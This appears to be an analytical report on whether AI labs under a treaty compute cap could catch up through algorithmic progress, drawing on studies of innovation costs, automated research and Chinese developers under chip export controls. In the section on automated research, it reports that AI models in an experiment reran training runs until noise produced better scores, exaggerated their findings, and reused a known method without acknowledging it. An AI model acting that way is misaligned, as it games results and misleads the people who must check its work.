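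*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes this to an extreme. It argues that the formula for effective compute, which multiplies compute by efficiency, misdescribes progress that has favoured large scale. In its alternative model, better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. If that were right, capability at labs under a fixed cap would eventually stop rising, because they would lack the compute to benefit from further algorithmic improvements.

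Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their evidence from very small models, and it does not support so strong a conclusion. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also well above the roughly 10²² FLOP at which they estimate their 2023 gains, so capped labs would start with the full benefit of the Transformer. It is still unclear how fast methods improve for a developer that keeps using the same amount of training compute.

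Two sets of small experiments suggest algorithmic progress of about 1.6-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) reports this rate for models with a fixed size and amount of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from successive years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At the largest budget, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Measured together, the improvements came to 1.57-fold a year. At 1.6-fold a year, capped labs would need about 13 years to match the frontier model in the worked example.

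A real capped lab would probably progress faster than that. Neither figure includes post-training, and Patel and Han also left out AI-generated synthetic data. Their largest runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute the cap would allow, and they acknowledge that some improvements only help larger models.

Ho compares two models trained with similar amounts of compute, which is much closer to the capped labs' position. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. He estimates from this that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year, which would let capped labs match the frontier model in about four to nine years. This is only one pair of models, and the newer one may have been trained on a stronger model's outputs. Still, 2- to 5-fold seems a better guide to a lab under a fixed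 cap than either 1.6-fold or 60-fold.

Better data could push capped labs towards the top of that range. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) attributes most measured progress to data. He notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI labs as far as he could tell. A capped lab could buy the same data without using more training compute. Ho adds that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and they point out that there is a limit to how much developers can filter the existing internet.

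A cap would also change what researchers work on. In a LessWrong discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the study's researchers observed that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, and that few people try to make algorithms work well with little computing power. Past data may therefore understate what is possible below a cap, although finding such algorithms would itself take computing power.

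### Compute outside the main training run

A cap that counted only pre-training would not limit post-training. Ho's survey lists individual post-training techniques with gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. It estimates a gain of about 10-fold on difficult science and mathematics tests for the early reasoning models, which learned to work through a problem at length before answering. In the worked example, an extra 10-fold gain would bring the catch-up date forward by about two years at 3-fold yearly growth. The higher estimates of yearly progress already include some of these gains, so adding the gains to those estimates would count some of them twice.

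Developers have already shifted compute towards post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes how OpenAI focused on post-training and used less total compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A regulator could, as MIRI's draft does, set a separate limit on post-training instead of counting it towards the cap.

Training data generated by another model is harder to account for. Ho notes that the usual count includes only the small model's own training run, not the compute that went into the larger model that generated the data. A capped lab could use a lot of compute to generate and check data with models it already had, then train on the best of it without exceeding the cap.

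The cap also doesn't cover inference, so a developer can improve results by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Each equal gain in performance tends to require several times as much computation. Scher thinks the cost of running a model matters little for dangerous uses, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replies that the cost does matter for the hardest tasks that are economically useful today.

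Barnett sees a possible safeguard in that a model that is dangerous only with a very large amount of computing per answer might need a big data centre, which inspectors would already be watching. They would then have to check what the models there were doing, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. A two-tier regime could not rely on capped labs lacking the computing power to run such models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a cap on training let them keep that compute, they could use far more of it to run their models than would be available to an international lab that had to build its own data centres.

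## Thirty-six training innovations and the compute needed to find them

Capped labs can catch up only as fast as someone finds better methods. If finding them takes very large experiments, the cap would slow these labs' research as well as limit their models, and the international lab could add a lead in algorithmic efficiency to its lead in compute. If small experiments are enough, the capped labs could keep raising A_cap on their own.

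### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute past discoveries took. He chose two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and listed 36 pre-training innovations used in them or in the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the compute for every model trained, including comparison runs. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. The Transformer paper, for example, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

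Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the cap in the MAGIC proposal. The one that took the most compute, a way of training models to predict several words at once, used about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Nine took almost no training compute. Most of those nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so they could be checked without training a whole model. Testing them can still require a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training over many chips was tested on the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

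Barnett then considered two strict compute limits, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 and eight H100s. Researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under either limit. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The limits he tested are a stricter type of limit than the cap in a two-tier regime. They restrict a developer's total operations over a period, for instance to 10²¹ FLOP a month, or the chips it may own. A two-tier cap restricts only the size of each training run, so a capped lab could run thousands of experiments as long as each stayed below the cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not have blocked any of the 36 innovations, even if regulators had counted all the experiments in each paper as one run.

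The trend over time is more favorable to the international lab. Among innovations that needed significant training compute, the amount needed rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. The finding that half of the innovations could have been developed under a strict limit therefore depends heavily on older work. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10²¹ FLOP, and seven of them took more than 6 × 10²². If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, when caps of that size might slow progress.

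Labs' growing use of compute does not prove that they needed more, however, because they had more available every year and little reason to use it sparingly. Barnett expects that labs under a cap would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas earlier and look for methods that suit small models.

A cap that governments kept lowering would restrict research much sooner. If efficiency triples each year, an absolute ceiling requires a cap of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years. If the experiments for each innovation had to fit within that amount, 23 of the 36 would still have been possible, but only one of the eight from 2024. This overstates the effect, since researchers could split the work into many legal runs. Still, a falling cap might slow the efficiency gains that make lowering it necessary.

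### What the count leaves out

Barnett's figures include only experiments reported in the papers that introduced each innovation. They leave out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This suggests that the search takes a lot of compute, though it isn't a ratio of failures to successes. Even if every innovation had taken ten times the reported compute, 29 of the 36 would each have stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP.

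The figures also leave out much of the later work showing that an innovation still helped in large models. A company needs that evidence before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The omission matters less for capped labs, which only need to know that a method works up to the cap and may legally test it there.

Secret innovations are a bigger gap in the evidence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic train at the largest scales and publish little about their methods, so their best innovations may have taken much more compute to find. Barnett also left out post-training. He thinks post-training experiments have probably used less compute, but that this could change as developers spend more on them.

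Finally, he counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 5% of the compute or 95%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain was almost a hundred times that of a better balance between model size and data. Yet according to Barnett's table, finding the better balance took about 2,600 times as much compute as developing the Transformer. One pair of cases proves little, but the Transformer was the most valuable discovery on the list and one of those that took the least compute.

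### Methods that help only at scale

A capped lab might still gain less from its discoveries than the international lab would. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent methods, which give similar gains at any scale, and compute-dependent methods, which do little for small models or even harm them but give large gains when developers train with much more compute.

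They tested the distinction on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training of the original design. They compared how many steps a model needed to reach the same prediction error with and without a given method. A gain of 2 means the method halved the compute needed, and a gain below 1 means it increased the compute needed.

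| Method | Type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (encode how far apart words are) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (arranges a calculation to suit the chip's memory) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
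| Multi-query attention (shares part of a calculation to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each word to only some earlier words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The three compute-independent methods helped at both model sizes, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute can make real progress. But their combined gain roughly halved in the larger model, which fits poorly with calling them compute-independent. The tests covered only two model sizes and short runs, so they cannot show whether the gain would keep shrinking as models grow.

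The evidence for compute-dependent methods is weaker. They became less harmful in the larger model, but according to the reported gains they never became useful. The reported gain for sparse attention looks wrong, though, because sparse attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified 110-million-weight model, which should give a gain above 1 under the team's formula.

The claim that these methods yield very large gains at scale therefore rests on older papers. Sanderson and colleagues use those papers to estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models.

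Henry Josephson, who worked on the experiments, thinks that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains so far. He argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that labs with a lot of compute therefore have an advantage in research too, because they can test ideas that look useless in small models. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that researchers may discard a method after a small test when it would have worked very well in a large one.

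The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at a leading lab, which is enough to spot a promising compute-dependent method. If Josephson is right, labs capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could still do this kind of research, since 100 H100s would take almost four months to reach the cap. The methods they missed would mostly be ones that help only above the cap, which they could not use in their own models anyway.

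Such methods would still widen the relative gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes estimates that efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If those rates applied to the two tiers, the international lab would gain a tenfold lead in efficiency in about four and a half years. But the lower rate comes from small models that used far less compute than the cap would allow, and the higher rate reflects training budgets that grew every year. An international lab that stopped scaling up would lose much of this advantage.

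### Automated research

The international lab might also widen its lead by using its better models to do the research. More efficient methods produce a more capable model, which then helps find still better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this loop would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips:

s + u × v > 1

Here s is the percentage by which a 1% rise in efficiency directly speeds up further improvements. It is low when the easy ideas have run out. A 1% rise in efficiency also makes models u% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability speeds up improvements by v%. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.4, u is 0.5 and v is 0.8. Then s + uv is 0.8, so growth slows. If AI became good enough at research to double v, s + uv would be 1.2 and growth would accelerate.

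The paper roughly estimates from existing data that, for the loop to sustain an acceleration by itself, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of model capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%, although it seems to be rising. On this estimate, the loop was helping in September 2026 but was still below that threshold.

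A shortage of compute could stop the loop from getting stronger, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how easily extra research labour can replace compute. In their main model, labour replaces compute easily, so adding many AI researchers could speed up progress even without more chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour can hardly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute and wages, so they could not settle which model is right.

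If progress depends on frontier-size experiments, as in one model, capped labs would fall behind in methods however many AI researchers they used, because only the international lab could run those experiments. If labour can replace compute, as in the other, capped labs could run huge numbers of AI researchers on small experiments, because the cap doesn't limit inference or the number of training runs.

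The capped labs would still need models good enough to do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: the same chips do more research, and fewer tasks require people. In the paper's model, the tasks depend on one another, so the remaining human work can delay everything else. An international lab whose models could do a step that still needed people at the capped labs might move much faster. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only part of the argument.

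### How well AI does research so far

Recent tests suggest that AI can do much of the work of research but is still poor at finding new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better post-training technique. Epoch compared their results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

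GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its technique slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated their findings. A lab using such systems would have to pay people to check every result.

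Newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, apparently from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and stopped after several bad results. Neither model fully matched the original, so the difficulty is in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

If the GPUs were H100s, 3,000 GPU-hours would supply about 1% of 10²⁴ FLOP. The human method beat both models, and a capped lab would have had enough compute for its own researchers to attempt the same task a hundred times.

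*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader task. The study gave each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research question of a different unpublished paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

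The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

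AI does much better on tasks where a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model. Capped labs could benefit a great deal, since such searches need many small runs and no large ones. But the gains may run out where a method is already near its limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of chip software running at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed.

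A later test supports the same conclusion as the two research experiments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work.

There is also little sign yet that AI has sped up algorithmic progress overall. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracked seven long-running efficiency problems, including image recognition, file compression and chess. It reported no clear acceleration in them, although solutions to a well-known list of mathematical problems did seem to be arriving faster. IFP, an American think tank, describes conflicting evidence from August 2026. Anthropic's own tests showed its capabilities rising faster than before, while Epoch AI's index showed no speedup.

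These results may not hold for long. Owen and Bye stress that current models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028. The designers of a regime meant to last for years should assume that automated research will eventually work.

### Secret and published discoveries

Whether a lead in research becomes a lead in models depends on what the international lab does with its discoveries. Suppose that each tier keeps its methods secret and that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. The standard economic model of innovation, from which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts, then implies that the efficiency ratio will settle at:

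A_int / A_cap = (R_int / R_cap)^r

R is research effort, which combines staff, AI researchers and compute for experiments. The exponent r is the return to research. The paper shows how to estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Staff at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so a reasonable guess is that effort grows threefold a year. That makes r about 1 if efficiency also grows threefold a year, and about 2 if it grows tenfold.

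An international lab with ten times the research effort would therefore have methods 10 to 100 times as efficient. Either way, this would add about two years to the capped labs' lag, because they would need that long to increase their own effort tenfold. In the earlier example with threefold growth, the lag would rise from 5.7 years to almost eight.

But the international lab may not have the larger research effort. A cap on training runs does not limit how many researchers a company employs or how many experiments it runs, and a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute. If the capped labs shared their methods with one another and together put in ten times the international lab's effort, its lead would shrink by about two years under the same formula. To keep its lead, the international lab needs a large share of the world's researchers and experimental compute, as well as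 permission to train larger models.

Automated research could give it that advantage if its models did far more research per chip. If this research loop became self-sustaining, the ratio would no longer settle at any value, and a secret lead could keep growing.

Secrecy would also deprive capped labs of methods they now get from published research. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued in DeepSeek-V3, and companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in the full list. If the international lab absorbed the leading companies' researchers and kept their work secret, each capped lab would have to rediscover much more. A secret lead also creates a political problem. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public, and so concentrate power in the company. Countries under the cap could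 raise the same concern about the international lab.

If the lab published everything, capped labs could use every method that works below the cap, and the efficiency ratio would fall back towards 1. The international lab would keep its advantage in compute and any gains from methods that need scale. But successful automated research would then shorten the capped labs' lag, because it would raise A for everyone. In the earlier example, the lag more than halves when annual efficiency growth rises from threefold to tenfold. Capped labs would also reach any absolute ceiling sooner.

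## Chinese developers under chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while American companies have been free to buy as many as they could afford. This is the closest real case to a two-tier regime. The controls limited Chinese developers' compute but left them free to improve their methods, so their record gives some idea of how far a compute shortage can hold back a lower tier.

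### What the United States restricted

The first rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. They ended sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market. It matched the H100's speed at training calculations but had slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it legally for only about seven months, until Washington extended the rules to it in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at training.

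The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later approved sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory, in return for a 25% tariff. But in July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

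China was limiting imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. Each company had US permission for perhaps 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November, a day after new US export rules came out, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

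Chinese developers also had ways around the controls. They could rent restricted chips in other countries until a 2026 rule closed that gap, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Some got chips through smugglers, and Technopolis News mentions an investigation into one firm suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The number of smuggled chips and the true size of the shortage are both uncertain.

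Chinese developers were still short of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. However, MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can afford far more.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its eleven-fold saving

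DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, convinced many people that the controls had failed. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.788 million H800 hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Meta had used 30.84 million H100 hours, about eleven times as much chip time, to train Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 did better than the Llama model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

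Nearly all of that saving comes from the design of the two models. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights on every word it processes, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Both trained on roughly 15 trillion words or parts of words, so Llama needed about eleven times as many operations. Meta decided against a mixture-of-experts design, and the saving reflects that choice as much as anything DeepSeek learned from a shortage of chips.

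The hours also leave out most of the work that led to the final run. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and test runs, which at leading labs use more compute than final training does. It also excludes the development of DeepSeek's own reasoning model, whose outputs helped refine DeepSeek-V3, and work done outside the company, where most of the innovations that Barnett catalogued in the model originated.

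A comparison with the best American models gives a similar ratio, but the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which came out a few months before R1.

For a compute cap, the size of a training run matters more than its price. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3 at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit in the MAGIC proposal, so the proposed treaty would have banned the run. But the run was only about a sixth the size of GPT-4's, and an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If the export controls had been meant to keep Chinese developers below an absolute ceiling at GPT-4's level, they would have failed within about two years of GPT-4's release.

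### The forecast of a two- to three-year lag

In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* that by 2027 a developer using older, permitted chips would pay roughly ten times as much for the same training. Such developers would soon be unable to afford frontier research, and the capability gap would grow. They would still reach any given level of capability two to three years after frontier developers, if better algorithms remained widely available.

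CNAS estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight to nine months. At that rate, making up a tenfold compute disadvantage takes 3.3 doublings, or 27 to 30 months.

At least some Chinese start-ups now face the tenfold disadvantage, although CNAS forecast the cost of a given training run and Epoch AI measured something different, total spending on compute. The long lag has not appeared. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of four to 14 months. That series runs to December 2025, and no later measurement comes near two years.

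CNAS forecast the cost penalty only if the controls stayed at the same technical threshold and were "maximally effective". Neither condition was met, and the forecast date has not yet arrived. But leaks and licences may not be the main reason for the short lag. Chinese developers' compute kept growing, so they did not have to wait for better algorithms to close the whole gap.

Suppose the upper tier has R times as much compute, both tiers' compute grows k-fold a year, and shared methods improve g-fold a year. The lower tier then matches a given frontier model after:

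lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln k)

For a tenfold compute gap, this formula gives CNAS's 27 to 30 months if k is 1, meaning that the lower tier's compute does not grow. If its compute instead grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI found for frontier training runs, the lag drops to ten months when efficiency triples each year and to seven months when it rises tenfold. The actual lag has been about that long. China's compute growth rate is uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks the capability gap has changed little because the overall compute gap has changed little.

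A lag of only three or four months is harder to explain this way. Another factor would have to contribute, such as training on American models' outputs or tests that overstate the Chinese models' abilities.

### How the gap in months changed

Most measurements since 2024 compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models, but Meta made the best ones in mid-2024. The comparison also leaves out Chinese closed models such as Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched in November 2026 without releasing the weights. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivals Anthropic and OpenAI, but that claim cannot be converted into a lag in months.

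The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that reached it, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts this gap in days, using an index designed to stay comparable over time from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the software engineer yaroslavvb, uses the same firm's main Intelligence Index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the British government's tests of hacking ability. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), the fourth source in the table, averages the lag over 18 benchmarks.

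| Source | What it measures | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Broad index of capabilities | 3 months on average (October 2025) | 4 months on average (since January 2026) |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Chinese models only | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 months (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
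| AISI | Hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |

On these measures, the gap held steady or shrank, except for a small rise from three months to four on Epoch AI's index. None of them shows the gap growing the way CNAS expected.

Some evidence points the other way. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, so it was wider afterwards. The head of Zhipu AI, quoted by Epoch AI, has also said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

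It is also easy to read too much into trends this short. In June 2026 Dborin extrapolated the lag on the Intelligence Index linearly and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He did not believe this projection, because the 18-benchmark average was flat. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

The measured lag depends more on the test than on the year. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, and five months behind on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it in five fields and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

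CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were private. The gap was widest on the private tests and on hacking. On a private test of translating software into other programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. They scored 97% and 100% on a high-school mathematics competition, but a test on which both models score near the maximum cannot show much of a gap. CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

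The 17-benchmark analysis found the same pattern. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind the frontier on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and those who are behind have good reason to do so if they want to look close to the frontier. So the private figures are probably the better guide to how useful or dangerous a model is.

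Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows how far such judgements can diverge. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up.

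A week after the announcement, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 76% for the leading US models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so those models would have been less capable in the hands of ordinary users.

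Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the model is Kimi K3 with more post-training. A cap on pre-training alone would therefore not have prevented the upgrade. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score, and released its weights on 4 November, 64 days after.

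Raschka's measure had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December because it adds a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Figures taken on release day therefore show the follower's lag at its smallest. The gap in scores can change faster. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the open-weight deficit on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to three, according to 佘's *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026). By 4 December the deficit was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models explain at least part of that increase, though Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in the index from time to time.

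For a single developer, money and skill can matter more than whether export controls restrict its access to chips. Amazon can buy whatever chips it likes, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag.

### Models that the leading labs keep internal

All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government planning a two-tier regime would want to know the lag between finished models, which is the public lag plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If an American lab waited four months before releasing a model and a Chinese lab waited one, a public lag of three months would mean a lag of six months between finished models.

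Nobody outside the labs knows those numbers, but the first one probably rose in 2026. In April Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, and warned that the four- to seven-month lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match them. In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

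CNAS recommended something like this in 2024 because limits on compute work better alongside export controls on the trained models. Keeping a model internal also gives followers no outputs to train on, and the model can help its developer with research long before anyone else has access. Epoch AI says the resulting speed-up is perhaps noticeable so far, but expects it to grow and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. The lag between public models may therefore understate how far ahead an exclusive lab could get.

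The Chinese case is a better guide to whether capped labs would stay below an absolute ceiling, because that depends only on what the capped labs can build. Chinese developers have reached each new level of capability in publicly released American models within about a year, and usually sooner since 2025.

### What would differ under a treaty cap

The most important difference favours the treaty. Export controls slowed the growth of Chinese compute but never stopped it, whereas a cap would freeze the size of a capped lab's largest run, so the ln k term would drop out of the formula above for the lower tier. With a tenfold compute gap and efficiency growing tenfold a year, the lag would be a year instead of seven months, and it would lengthen as long as the international lab kept scaling up. The compute gap under MAGIC's cap would also start at several hundredfold.

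A treaty cap would restrict research less than chip export controls do. A shortage of chips limits everything a developer does with chips, including running experiments and serving customers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so the controls restrict the work that produces new methods. Capped labs would have no limit on their total compute, so they should improve their methods faster than Chinese developers have with scarce chips.

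Evasion could weaken a treaty's caps more or less than it weakens export controls. To enforce export controls, American officials have to trace chips through foreign resellers and data centres, in countries that may not want to help. A treaty could put inspectors inside every member's data centres, which should catch more violations. But each missed violation would do more harm, because a single undetected training run above the cap produces a finished model that its owner can copy without limit, whereas a smuggled chip adds a little to a developer's compute.

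American labs compete for customers, so they release their best models within months, and Chinese developers can study them, use them and train on their outputs. After o1 appeared, several other labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. An international lab without rivals could keep its models and methods to itself, which should widen the gap. But competition also pushes American labs to keep improving, and Chinese developers have stayed seven months behind them as they did. If the international lab paused for safety testing, as advocates want it to be able to, a lead of that size would be gone in seven months or less.

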